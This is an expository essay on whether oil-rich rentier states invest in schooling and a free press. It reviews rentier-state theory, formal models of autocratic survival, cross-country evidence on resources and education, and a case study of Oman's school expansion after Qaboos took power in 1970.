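# Public education and information investment in states that do not need their citizens

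## Why governments pay for schools and tolerate a free press

Some governments get most of their money from oil, gas or minerals and collect little from their own people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. They raise the question of whether a state that can pay its bills without its people's work and taxes will still teach and inform them. Teaching builds human capital, meaning the skills, knowledge and health that make people productive. Informing people takes literacy classes, libraries, public statistics and a free press, which together may be called information investment. A state pays for some of these and only has to permit others. Scholars of oil states have given two opposite answers, and there are real countries that fit each one.

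### Resource rents and the rentier state

A resource rent is income from oil, gas or minerals above the cost of extracting them. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A government can collect its share by charging a royalty for the right to extract, taxing the oil company's profits, or owning the company. In each case, the amount it collects depends on geology and the world price, and hardly at all on how many of its citizens can read.

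In *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi set four conditions for calling a state a rentier state. First, rent must predominate in the economy, which he conceded is a matter of judgement. Second, the rent must come from abroad, a condition he took from Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran. Domestic rent has to come out of what people in the country produce, whereas foreign buyers of oil can support a country that produces little else. Third, only a few people must be involved in generating the rent, while the majority only distribute or spend it. A country with a large tourist trade fails this condition if most of its people work for the money. Fourth, the government must be the main recipient of the rent. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue, and no more than 2 to 3% of the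 labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, similarly distinguished productive states, which tax a domestic economy, from allocative states, whose main economic activity is distributing income from abroad. Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* extended the argument beyond the Arab world. Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia had very different governments during the oil booms of the 1970s, but Karl found that all five came to rely on petrodollars and public spending at the expense of statecraft, with disappointing results. In *The Political Challenge of Escaping the Resource Curse*, Karl (2007) attributed the problem to the political arrangements that develop around extraction rather than to the oil itself, so two countries with the same oil income could treat their people quite differently.

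### Six reasons to invest in people

Apart from goodwill, a government has at least six reasons to want people who can read, work and find things out. Oil money affects some of these reasons more than others.

| Reason | What the government gains | What oil money does to the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future taxes | Schooled workers earn more and pay more tax | Weakens it severely, since revenue no longer depends on earnings |
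| Votes | Voters reward good schools and punish bad ones | Leaves it in place where elections are real, though untaxed citizens may press less hard for elections |
| Fear of revolt | People with decent services have less cause to rebel | Leaves it in place, and makes the state a richer prize for rebels |
| Soldiers | An army wants recruits who can read orders and run equipment | Weakens it in part, since money can hire foreigners and buy weapons |
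| Loyalty taught in school | Lessons can teach obedience to the ruler | Leaves it in place and pays for the lessons |
| Information about officials | Newspapers and statistics expose officials who steal or fail | Weakens it in part, since a badly run district costs an oil-funded treasury less |

People who own factories or farms also profit directly from skilled workers, whatever the tax rate, so if they run the government they may pay for schools for that reason. *The Simple Analytics of Elite Behaviour Under Limited State Capacity* (Bourguignon and Verdier, 2010) makes this central to its model of elites, in which the incentive to tax, redistribute and build up the state depends on whether what an elite controls complements or substitutes for what other groups bring to production. Literate workers make a textile mill more valuable, but they add much less to the value of an oil field because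 so few people work there.

The last two reasons in the table are less familiar than the others. Rulers have used schools to produce compliant subjects as well as capable ones, and in some models of dictatorship the ruler has a reason to tolerate newspapers, which report on officials he cannot watch himself. Neither reason requires the kind of education that raises wages, since a ruler who wants only obedience can get it with a few years of primary school and a patriotic textbook.

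### What a year of school returns to the treasury

An illustrative calculation shows how much hangs on the tax reason. Suppose that a year of schooling costs the government 1,000 and raises the pupil's earnings by 250 a year for 30 years, starting a year later. These are generous assumptions. Money that arrives later is worth less now, so the government discounts each year's gain at 5%. The present value of the extra earnings is

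250 × (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 3,843.

A government that taxes earnings at 30% recovers about 1,153 of the extra earnings from each pupil-year of schooling, which is more than it spent. At a 5% tax rate, it recovers about 192 and loses about 800. The break-even rate is about 26%. If schooling no longer raises wages, the government recovers nothing at any tax rate and needs one of the other five reasons to spend on schools.

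A ruler's time horizon also matters. A ruler who taxes at 30% but expects to lose power in ten years, and cares only about revenue until then, recovers about 579. Even a tax-funded government can therefore underspend if its leader's hold on power is insecure.

Low taxes remove the government's financial incentive to pay for schooling, but families still have one. At a 5% tax rate the pupil keeps about 3,651 of the extra earnings, so the year of school is an excellent investment for any family that can find the 1,000 to pay for it. That incentive weakens if the economy rewards schooling less, and Nancy Birdsall and Sabot (2000) argued in *Natural Resources, Human Capital, and Growth* that resource wealth tends to have this effect too. One mechanism they described is Dutch disease, in which resource exports drive up the currency and domestic costs until other industries struggle to compete.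 Another is that resource-rich governments tend to subsidise capital, which leaves little demand for workers with moderate education. In the example, if the annual gain falls from 250 to 125, a pupil taxed at 5% keeps about 1,825 instead of 3,651, and the tax rate at which the treasury breaks even doubles to about 52%.

### The case for generosity

One camp in comparative politics expects oil-rich rulers to spend heavily on their people, while the other expects them to spend almost nothing. Eibl and Hertog (2023) observed in *From Rents to Welfare* that the field's theories disagree this sharply on few other questions.

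In rentier state theory, the first camp, rulers keep people loyal or quiet by giving them benefits, a practice called co-optation. Beblawi traced it in the Gulf to Kuwait in the early 1950s, when Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the government buy land from the notable families at prices hardly related to its market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates adopted the system within a decade or two. Schools, clinics and social security followed, as did a government job for most citizens who wanted one. The services were free or very cheap, and Beblawi judged them "usually adequate, sometimes excellent". He argued that citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less of a say in how the state is run, and that the budget turns into a list of promises to spend.

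On this reasoning, a school is a benefit like cheap petrol. It works only if parents value it, but the ruler gains nothing extra if the pupils learn a trade.

In Beblawi's account of the Gulf, foreigners did much of the productive work and earned their living by it, but they received hardly any of the privileges of the rent economy, and the restrictions on them tightened as oil wealth grew in the 1970s. Benefits depended on citizenship, not economic usefulness. This is only partly reassuring for a population that fears becoming useless. Citizens did well without being needed as workers, but they belonged to a group that excluded other residents.

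Rentier theory, however, explains what rulers gain from generosity but not why they need to be generous to gain it. Eibl and Hertog complained that its proponents treat welfare as a nearly automatic product of oil revenue and never explain why a ruler would decide to share it. A ruler who can keep order with a well-paid guard and a few enriched clans may see no need to build schools.

### The case for neglect

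The second camp builds formal models from that calculation. In a 2004 model by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, a kleptocrat survives by divide and rule. Whenever one group moves to depose him, he punishes it and pays off the group whose help it needs. Resource rents fund the payoffs, and ordinary people get little because the ruler's wealth does not depend on a thriving economy.

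Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, built a fuller model, which covers the press as well as services. A leader stays in office by satisfying a winning coalition of W people. In a directly elected presidency W is half the electorate, while in a junta it may be a few dozen officers. The leader can offer private goods (z), which only the coalition receives, and public goods (g), which everyone receives. With the notation slightly changed, the budget is

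R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z.

R is money from oil or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, t is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with public goods because healthy and informed people work better. On the right-hand side, p is the price of a unit of public goods, and each private good costs one unit per coalition member. The leader keeps what is left.

An extra unit of public goods costs p and raises tax revenue by N·t·f′(g), where f′(g) is the extra output per taxpayer. When t is close to zero, the extra unit brings in almost no tax, as in the schooling example. R does not depend on g. Coalition size also matters, because a leader can afford private rewards for a hundred generals but not for ten million voters, so leaders with large coalitions turn to public goods.

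Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also assume that an uprising is more likely to succeed when the government provides more public goods (g), because some of those goods help people organise. A leader who faces a credible threat of revolt can either expand public goods until people no longer want to rebel or cut them until people no longer can. Cutting them shrinks the economy, which immediately reduces a leader's revenue if he depends on taxes but hardly affects it if he has oil. It also shifts spending towards private rewards, which makes the inner circle more afraid of losing its place and so more loyal.

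Oil makes the threat of rebellion worse. Under a narrow regime most people see little of the oil money and could expect much more under a broader one, so rebellion becomes more tempting as R grows, and the leader has to cut further to prevent it. In the paper's numerical example, revolt is a real danger when the coalition has between 39 and 662 people, and the leader prefers to cut when it has fewer than 494. A companion paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, adds that even a dictator with a small coalition may benefit from expanding public goods if he has no oil income.

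A frightened ruler first cuts coordination goods, which are public goods that also help citizens organise against the ruler. *Development and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2005) lists four: political rights such as free speech and assembly, more general human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, press freedom, and accessible higher education. It classes primary education, health care and public transport separately, as goods an autocrat can safely provide. Its examples are Fidel Castro's clinics in Cuba and the North Korean government's commitment to raising literacy above 95%.

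The pessimistic prediction is weaker for primary schools than for newspapers and universities. In the models, an oil-rich dictator has a reason to suppress newspapers and limit university places. He merely lacks a reason to pay for primary schools, and any of the other reasons could still lead him to fund them. A country with full primary classrooms and no independent newspaper is therefore consistent with the theory.

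The evidence behind the models is also much stronger on the press than on schools. In a study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that press freedom and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%. Some of this effect may be reverse causation, since a regime that is already losing power may be unable to censor newspapers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their own model on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where the ruling coalition was smallest and unrest was growing, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of national income was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in "core public goods" five years later. Where the coalition was large, the extra income made no significant difference.

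Their index of core public goods combined civil liberties, radios per thousand people, general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue, but it included no measure of schooling. The results also fit the model imperfectly. Under the model, oil should have mattered only when unrest was growing, but its own coefficient stayed negative and significant when unrest was falling.

Eibl and Hertog tried to reconcile the two camps. They accepted the formal models' prediction that an oil-rich ruler who faces no threat will tend to steal and neglect his citizens, but argued that he becomes generous when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Oil revenue lets him pay for both soldiers and schools without raising taxes. If they are right, rentier theory describes rulers who face such a threat, and the formal models describe the rest.

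### What the cases test

Writers on artificial intelligence draw on this literature because, if machines did most paid work, governments could have revenue that does not depend on their people's skills, as oil exporters do. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the resulting loss of incentives to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

Cross-country statistics help show whether oil states usually neglect their citizens. Oman before and after 1970 tests whether fear of revolt can lead a ruler to invest in citizens, as the need for taxes does elsewhere. Equatorial Guinea, which has similar rents per person, shows what a ruler does without that fear. Turkmenistan shows how much schooling survives when the ruler mainly wants it to produce loyalty. Saudi Arabia tests whether schools teach much when their graduates go onto the state payroll, and the treatment of the press in oil-rich dictatorships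 tests whether rulers still want independent news about their officials.

The remaining cases are from richer or more democratic countries. Colombian towns receive both local taxes and oil royalties, so researchers can compare how the same local government spends each. The oil counties of the American South show whether new wealth reached the schools of Black residents whom the state had shut out of voting. In Norway and Alaska, voters gained control of the oil money, so those cases show how far votes alone can protect public investment when the government needs little tax revenue.

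## Do countries with more oil spend less on education?

Countries that depend heavily on natural resources tend to spend a smaller share of national income on education. Yet poor countries that became oil producers after 1950 on average ended up with more schooling than neighbours that found no oil. Both findings can be true of the same country, because oil can raise national income faster than it raises the school budget. Economists have disagreed since about 2000 over which finding matters more and how reliable each is.

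### Evidence that resource-dependent countries neglect schools

Birdsall and Sabot reported in 2000 that resource-abundant developing countries invested less in education than other developing countries. Thorvaldur Gylfason tested the idea on a larger group of countries the same year in *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development*, which the *European Economic Review* published in 2001. He compared education with natural capital's share of national wealth, using World Bank estimates for 1994 that divide wealth into physical capital (such as buildings and machines), human capital, and natural capital.

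Countries with a larger share of their wealth in natural capital scored lower on all three measures of education Gylfason tried. Across 90 countries, public education spending was lower by 1% of national income for each extra 18 percentage points in that share. The fitted line predicts spending of about 4.3% of national income in a country with a tenth of its wealth in natural capital, and about 2.7% in one with four tenths. Across 52 countries, the expected schooling of a girl starting school was one year shorter for each extra five points, and the pattern for boys was almost the same. Across 91 countries, secondary enrolment was nearly ten percentage points lower for each extra five points.

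Of the three results, the one for spending is the most direct evidence of what governments choose, but it is also the weakest. Natural capital accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in spending between countries, compared with about a third for the other two measures. Nigeria spent as little as 1% of its income on education in the 1990s, but so did Haiti, which has no oil industry. Botswana, whose economy depends on diamonds, was among the world's biggest spenders.

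Poverty also explains part of the enrolment gap. Poor countries often have a large share of their wealth in natural capital because they have little other wealth, and they have few secondary schools for the same reason. When Gylfason held 1965 income constant, a natural capital share ten points higher was associated with enrolment about 9 points lower, roughly half the gap in the raw comparison.

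*Is there a natural resource curse on education spending?* (2016), a later paper by Lara Cockx and Nathalie Francken, followed 140 countries from 1995 to 2009. It found that resource dependence reduced public education spending as a share of GDP, after controlling for other influences. The effect came mainly from point-source resources, such as oil and minerals, which companies extract from a few small areas and whose income governments can easily capture.

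In the working-paper version, Cockx and Francken suggested that resource wealth could reduce education spending because governments with resource income answer less to their citizens, and because resource industries crowd out the industries that need skilled workers. They added in a companion paper that resource wealth may give a government a false sense of security, and that unstable commodity prices make spending hard to plan.

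That companion paper, *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East and North Africa* (2015), estimates the size of the effect in 17 countries. A rise of ten percentage points in the natural share of wealth went with a fall in public education spending of about 0.3% of GDP. For the same rise in oil's share alone, the fall was 0.36%. Cockx and Francken compared each country with itself at different times, so lasting differences such as colonial history could not produce the result. However, they had only 39 observations, and the education result disappeared when they allowed for changes that affected all the countries in the same period. They argued that their statistical tests showed this adjustment was unnecessary.

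### Evidence that resource wealth pays for schools

Jean-Philippe Stijns reached the opposite conclusion in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2001), using data on 102 countries from 1970 to 1999. He found that countries with more mineral wealth had more human capital, even when he compared countries at similar levels of development. He also tested whether better-educated countries were better at finding minerals, and concluded that this did not explain the result. *World Development* published the study in 2006.

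Stijns estimated that an extra dollar of resource rent generated five cents of extra education spending a year. By Gylfason's figures, the world spent almost 5% of national income on education in 1997, so governments seem to have spent about the same share of resource income on education as of other income. Stijns explained the result with the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that a mine or an oil field has weak links to other local industries but provides the government with a lot of revenue.

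In a later comparison, Stijns (2009) ranked countries by subsoil wealth per person. Countries in the top quarter had about 12% lower female illiteracy than those in the bottom quarter, and women there averaged about a year and a half more schooling. These differences shrank but did not reverse when he matched countries on economic development and political instability.

A country's earlier history could distort any of these comparisons. For example, if colonial powers set up harsher governments in places known to have minerals, the effects of those governments may look like effects of the minerals in modern data. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, tried to avoid this problem by studying 17 countries whose resource wealth was new. Sixteen had produced less than one barrel of oil or gas per person in 1950 and later passed ten barrels a year. The other was Botswana, whose new wealth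 came from diamonds. Smith used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these countries after large-scale production began with the change in countries in the same region that stayed resource-poor.

In the nine developing countries with usable data, average schooling rose by 0.89 years more than in the comparison countries. The gap opened only after production took off and reached about 1.2 years by the end of the period Smith followed. In the rich countries, such as Norway and the United Kingdom, schooling rose slightly less than elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the countries, the estimated gain was 0.41 years, which was also not statistically significant.

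Infant mortality in the developing countries fell by 1.1 percentage points more than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence, because the relative decline had begun before production did. Smith therefore also compared each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected countries that shows what would probably have happened without the resources. Infant mortality was lower than in the synthetic control in six countries, higher in three, and about the same in two.

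But the new producers' democracy scores were about 1.4 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than they would otherwise have been. In Smith's data for Africa and the Middle East, 16 of the 32 countries that were undemocratic in 1970 and stayed resource-poor had become democracies by 2008. None of the eight undemocratic resource producers had. This combination of more schooling and less political freedom roughly fits the argument of Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, who classed primary education as safe for an autocrat and free speech as dangerous. However, Smith's figures do not separate primary schools from universities, so they cannot test the whole argument.

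Smith also left out the countries that inspired rentier theory. He dropped 27 countries that were already resource-rich at the start, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Iran, Iraq and Venezuela.

### Dependence and abundance

Gylfason and Stijns disagree partly because they measured different things. Gylfason's natural share measures resource dependence, or how large resources are relative to the rest of the economy. Stijns used subsoil wealth per person, which measures resource abundance. Norway's peak oil and gas production per person was more than 20 times Nigeria's, but Nigeria can still be more dependent on resources because it has much less other wealth.

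Resource dependence, measured as natural capital's share of total wealth, is a biased measure for studying education because neglecting schools raises it. Suppose two countries each have natural capital of 20 per person and physical capital of 20. One has educated its people well and has human capital of 60, so natural capital makes up 20% of its wealth. The other has neglected its schools and has human capital of 10, so natural capital makes up 40%. The second country appears twice as resource-dependent because of its poor schooling, although both have the same resources.

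Gylfason acknowledged in a footnote that education lowers the natural share in this way. He thought the bias was minor in his results on economic growth, because other measures of dependence, such as the share of workers in primary industries, led to similar findings. But a country that fails to educate its people will probably have more of them working in farming and mining too.

The World Bank's natural capital figures, which Cockx and Francken used, count cropland, pasture, forests and protected areas as well as oil. A poor farming country can therefore score as highly resource-dependent even though its government cannot fund itself from rents and has to tax its farmers.

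Measures of abundance may err in the opposite direction. A country has to explore for oil and attract investment before it can produce any, and well-run countries may do this better. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, which used petroleum geology to get around this problem, reports evidence that they do, and concludes that studies which ignore it can substantially underestimate the harm oil does to democracy and to a state's ability to tax. A simple correlation between oil per person and schooling could also make oil's effect on schooling look better than it is, though not necessarily by as much.

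Dependence is also a defensible measure. Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, used the share of rents in GDP because oil can affect a budget only once money from it reaches the treasury, which is a fair reason in a study of rentier states. The same debate continues in research on growth, where Viguié (2025), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, found that the apparent harm from depending on critical minerals came largely from bias in the dependence measure.

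### The trouble with GDP

Dividing by GDP causes a further problem because oil itself raises GDP. Suppose an oil discovery doubles a country's income from 100 to 200, while its school spending rises from 4 to 6. Suppose also that a country without oil but with the same income of 200 spends 10.

| | National income | School spending | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country before oil | 100 | 4 | 4% |
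| The country after oil | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| An equally rich country without oil | 200 | 10 | 5% |

School spending has grown by half but fallen by a quarter as a share of income. A researcher who looks only at the share will report that oil harmed education, even though schools have more money.

Controlling for GDP does not solve this. A regression that holds GDP constant compares the oil country with the equally rich country without oil and shows a shortfall of 4, even though the oil country has gained 2 compared with its own past. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* (2016) describes the same problem in research on corruption. Oil states can look unusually corrupt for their income because oil made them richer without making them less corrupt. In a 2005 study of oil and democracy, the political scientist Michael Herb estimated what each country's income would have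 been without its rents and controlled for that instead.

The gain of 2 matters to a family that wants to know whether oil brought more money for schools, but the shortfall of 4 is a better guide to the government's priorities, since it shows how little of its new capacity the government used for teaching. Neither figure measures how much the pupils learned, and if a boom pushes up teachers' wages, a larger budget may buy little extra teaching.

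The same arithmetic applies to Cockx and Francken's regional estimate. If a government spends 5% of GDP on schools, a fall of 0.3 percentage points leaves 4.7%. Actual spending still rises if GDP grows by more than about 6.4%, and an oil boom can easily add that much. Higher oil prices raise both the estimated value of oil reserves and the money value of GDP, so dependence can go up and the education share down without any cut to a school budget. This may be why the regional result disappeared once Cockx and Francken controlled for changes common to all the countries, such as movements in the oil price.

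This arithmetic accounts for only part of the disagreement. If Stijns's five cents in the dollar applied to the example, school spending would rise from 4 to 9 and its share of income would rise slightly, to 4.5%, whereas Cockx and Francken's 140-country result implies that the share should fall. Stijns studied an earlier period and measured resources differently, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap reflects a real change in what governments do.

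### What the average can hide

On balance, the evidence suggests that resource-rich governments often spend a smaller share of income on education than other governments with the same income, but they do not usually abandon it. In developing countries, new resource wealth has on average increased years of schooling. That result would be hard to explain if governments funded schools only because they needed tax revenue.

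An average like this can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If oil led half of all rulers to add two years of schooling and the other half to cut two, the average effect would be zero even though oil had changed schooling in every country. Smith's results for individual countries show some of this spread. Of eight developing countries, five ended up with more schooling than their synthetic controls, Gabon and Botswana by a wide margin. Two showed almost no difference, and one fell behind by nearly two years.

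The type of government may account for some of the variation. Endrikat found that autocracy and resource dependence together reduced education spending, with slight evidence that they raised spending on social protection and no sign that they raised military spending. This pattern fits a ruler who wants to keep people quiet but has little use for their skills. In the United States, where state governments answer to voters, James (2017) found in *Natural resources and education outcomes in the United States* that resource-rich states spent far more on public education than resource-poor ones. Autocracies also differ from one another, which Eibl and Hertog try to explain by the organised threats their rulers face.

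Families' decisions can also push the average in either direction. Gradstein and Ishak (2020), in *We Don't Need No Education*, linked the schooling of about 580,000 people in 16 African countries to the oil price during their childhoods. In oil-producing provinces, high prices before the age of five led to more schooling. High prices between the ages of 10 and 14 had no clear effect or reduced it, and the reductions were mainly among girls. Gradstein and Ishak reasoned that a lasting windfall helps parents pay for school but also makes a child's future less dependent on wages. The money increases schooling more when it arrives early, because early learning makes later learning easier. Two countries with the same oil income could therefore get different results because one has more small children.

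Gylfason remains pessimistic, but his more recent conclusion is conditional. *Natural Resources and Education* (2025), his review of the literature, concludes that education may suffer if resources attract colonialists and rent seekers (people who compete for a share of the rents instead of producing anything) or create strife. That leaves open what happens when a ruler has oil and a reason to want educated citizens. Smith's schooling data don't help much here because they omit both Oman, where school policy changed abruptly under a new ruler in 1970, and Equatorial Guinea.

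## Oman before and after 1970

Oman began exporting oil in August 1967, and for almost three years Sultan Said bin Taimur spent hardly any of the income on schools. In July 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him, and within a year the country had at least seven times as many pupils. Oil income changed little between Said's last years and Qaboos's first, so oil alone cannot explain either man's school policy.

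### Oil money without schools

Said distrusted much of what oil could buy. Time magazine reported that he forbade his 600,000 subjects to own cars or go to the cinema, and that the gates of Muscat, the capital, closed at sundown. He did allow some state schools. According to Muscat Daily, the first opened in Salalah in 1936, and Said opened a branch in Muscat in 1940, long before he had oil. But in 1970 there were still only three, with about 900 pupils and 30 teachers. According to an encyclopaedia entry titled *Oman*, the pupils were all boys whom the sultan had personally chosen. American missionaries ran a school for 50 girls.

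Said had the money to do more. According to the World Bank's *Oman* (1977), his government took in 39.6 million rials in 1969, nearly all of it from oil, and spent about 5 million. From late 1967 to the end of 1970, oil brought in about 110 million rials, and all development projects together received about 3 million.

Eibl and Hertog report that the 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. If the education share applies to the World Bank's spending total for that year, education received about 30,000 rials, or $73,000. Said saved most of the oil money, and even the army got only a small part of it. Country Studies notes that his finances and the state's were virtually the same.

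Sultan Said bin Taimur had a horror of debt, but thrift was not his only motive for restricting schooling. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, he evidently thought even primary schools were dangerous.

Britain protected and advised the sultanate, and its officials kept urging Said to spend. Files in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Political development* cover frequent talks in 1967 and 1968 in which the consul-general, D. C. Carden, discussed how Said could win more support before Britain withdrew from the Gulf in 1971. However, Said had less than three years of oil income, and by 1969 he had commissioned some development schemes for Muscat, Matrah and Salalah.

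### The rebellion and the coup

In 1965 the Dhofar Liberation Front, a leftist and nationalist group, started an insurgency in Dhofar, the southern region where Said had his palace. Its members complained that Oman stayed poor while oil money came in and living standards rose in neighbouring countries. Hunger, oppression and the promise of progress motivated ordinary fighters more than Marxist ideas did.

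Halliday, in *Class Struggle in the Arab Gulf*, recorded that the rebels controlled two-thirds of Dhofar and that the group became the Popular Front for the Liberation of the Occupied Arab Gulf at a conference in September 1968. The rebels now wanted to overthrow the neighbouring sheikhs as well as the sultan.

Eibl and Hertog consider this change crucial. A ruler facing separatists has little reason to improve schools across the country, because better services rarely satisfy people who want their own state. He usually sends troops, and may even withhold services from the region as punishment. But an organised movement that aims to take over the national government (a centre-seeking threat) competes with him for the support of the whole population.

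In 1969 a second group began organising discontented young people in the north. In a review that December, the British consul-general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971 and regretted that he had refused to provide the schools and hospitals that might have won over young Omanis. The second group's attack on the armed forces in the north in 1970 triggered the coup against Said. Marriott (2020), in *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman*, describes a British-organised operation in which soldiers chased Said through his palace and threatened to burn him to death with a phosphorus grenade. Said, who had four bullet wounds, signed his abdication and went into exile in London.

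### What Qaboos built

Within days of taking power, Qaboos made decisions on schools, health facilities and water supply. The World Bank's figures show how quickly spending and enrolment grew. The school figures are for the school year beginning in the year shown.

| | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million rials) | 39.6 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 459.4 |
| Total spending (million rials) | 5.1 | 20.6 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 495.5 |
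| Defence and security (million rials) | 4.5 | 12.4 | 16.1 | 26.7 | 241.0 |
| Education (million rials) | not listed | not listed | 1.3 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| State schools | 3 | 16 | 41 | 68 | 207 |
| Pupils | 900 | 6,941 | 15,332 | 24,481 | 55,752 |
| Girls among them | 0 | 1,136 | 1,950 | 4,072 | 15,044 |

Total spending more than doubled between 1970 and 1971, while revenue rose by only about a tenth. British diplomats reported that enrolment grew from 750 pupils in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. The World Bank gave a lower figure, which it took from Oman's education ministry.

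The share of girls among the state's pupils rose from zero to 16% in the first year and 27% by 1975. The government could use oil money to hire teachers without first educating Omanis for the job, and most came from abroad. In 1975/76 Egypt supplied 1,302 of the 2,230 teachers, while the number of Omani teachers had fallen to 320 from 421 three years earlier.

In 1975/76 Oman had 55,752 pupils, but only 200 were in secondary school. Most children had started too recently to get that far, but many had also dropped out or repeated years. There were 5,752 first-graders in 1970/71 and only 1,836 sixth-graders five years later, so at most a third of the first-graders could have reached sixth grade on time.

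Education was also cheap compared with the war. It took about 3% of government spending in 1971 and 2% in 1975, while defence and security took 35% and 49%. Eibl and Hertog argue, broadly correctly, that oil spared Qaboos an acute choice between military and civilian spending, but the budget was in deficit from 1972. In February 1975, a year after the oil price had quadrupled, a newspaper report headed *Oman has credit problem* described Qaboos telling his ministers not to increase spending or sign new construction contracts.

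Literacy took longer to spread. AlMawali, AlHarthi and AlRasbi cite UNESCO figures showing that nearly 66% of adults were illiterate in 1970. The state taught adults as well as children, and by 1998 the country had 192 adult education facilities. Adult literacy reached 94.8% in 2015, up from 81% a decade earlier, according to Oxford Business Group's *Education & Training* (2017). The rise was not due to adult classes alone, because by 2015 most Omanis under 50 had grown up with the new schools.

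### Whose fear, and of what?

Eibl and Hertog's evidence that fear drove the expansion comes mainly from confidential British records. Qaboos and the British both believed that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution. After a conversation in April 1971, a British official noted that the new sultan "fully realized" how much Oman's stability depended on rapid development. Eibl and Hertog argue that diplomats had no reason to flatter Qaboos in secret reports, since they had criticised his father freely.

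Said faced rebels who sought to take over the central government for almost two years, but he still refused to build schools. He withheld public goods while his son Qaboos expanded them in response to the same rebels, and these are the two opposite responses in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model. The rebellion convinced Qaboos and Said's British backers that they had to replace Said. Fear of the rebels therefore led to schools in Oman by bringing about a change of ruler. If Said had been more secure, he might have kept both his throne and his policy.

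Britain's role further complicates this history. Phillips and Hunt (2017) note in *Without Sultan Qaboos We Would Be Yemen* that all but one of Said's ministers were British, and that British defence officials feared a "micro-Vietnam" in Arabia. *The Making of a Client* (Power, 2026) covers Qaboos's education by the British, which took up much of the decade from 1954. His forces still had 215 British officers in 1972, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Oman* (1973).

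British advice cannot be the whole explanation, because Said had ignored it for years and Qaboos kept asking for development projects himself. The British also wanted schools largely because they too feared the rebels, so their influence leaves open whose fear mattered but gives little reason to doubt that fear played a part. British involvement does make Oman a doubtful guide to countries without such a patron. A foreign protector can push a ruler to provide welfare, as Britain did, or supply enough soldiers that he never needs to provide it.

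Qaboos had another motive, which was that he needed to justify deposing his own father, Said. In his first statement as sultan, he condemned Said's failure to use the new wealth for the people. Phillips and Hunt describe how the official story of a national "renaissance" under Qaboos later crowded out other explanations of Oman's progress. New schools would have helped him justify the coup even if the rebels had been weaker.

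It is also unclear how much the schools did to end the war. A British dispatch reported as early as 1970 that the beginnings of civilian government were winning Dhofaris back. But defence spending rose steeply, Iran sent military help from late 1972, and the rebels held out until 1976.

### Testing the theory in other countries

To find out whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They used a scale from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures political conditions in each country. The scale rates movements that want to change the political system fundamentally and have mass support from 0 to 4. A score of 3 means the movement posed a substantial danger to the regime, and they counted a threat as serious if it scored 3 or higher. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as centre-seeking and put separatist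 movements in their own group. Once a country had faced a serious threat, they treated it as threatened for every later year. They defined oil-rich countries as those that consistently received at least $500 of oil rent per person.

Their main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what enrolment would have been in each threatened country without the threat. They first used unthreatened countries to find patterns that enrolment had followed over time, such as a rapid rise in one period and a slowdown in another. They then measured how closely each threatened country had followed those patterns before its threat began, and projected its enrolment forward, assuming that it would have kept following them. If the projection was 30% and actual enrolment was 45%, the estimated effect was 15 percentage points. The calculations also allowed for differences in income, war, democracy and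 other conditions.

The table shows the average effects on enrolment in percentage points, with the number of threatened countries in brackets.

| Threat | Schooling | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-seeking | Secondary | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 (13) |
| Centre-seeking | Primary | +9.7 (7) | −5.9 (8) |
| Separatist | Secondary | +0.4 (4) | −5.5 (6) |
| Separatist | Primary | −8.9 (3) | +11.5 (4) |

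In the 15 years after a centre-seeking threat began, secondary enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 points higher than projected. Access to basic education and health care also became more equal. No other combination of threat and oil wealth brought such consistent gains. Eibl and Hertog argue that this is because threatened rulers without oil could less easily afford to be generous.

They trust the primary school results less. Even poor countries often reached nearly full primary enrolment, which left little room for improvement, and the projections fitted the years before the threat less well. A second test, using difference-in-differences, showed no clear pattern for primary schools.

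That second test also gives a smaller effect for secondary schools. Its coefficients imply that a country with $8,000 of oil rent per person, about Oman's level between 1995 and 2014, would gain about 8 points after a centre-seeking threat and about 9 after a separatist one. So the contrast between the two kinds of threat in secondary enrolment depends on the method. The evidence for a contrast is stronger for equal access to education and health care, where only centre-seeking threats brought larger gains in countries with more oil.

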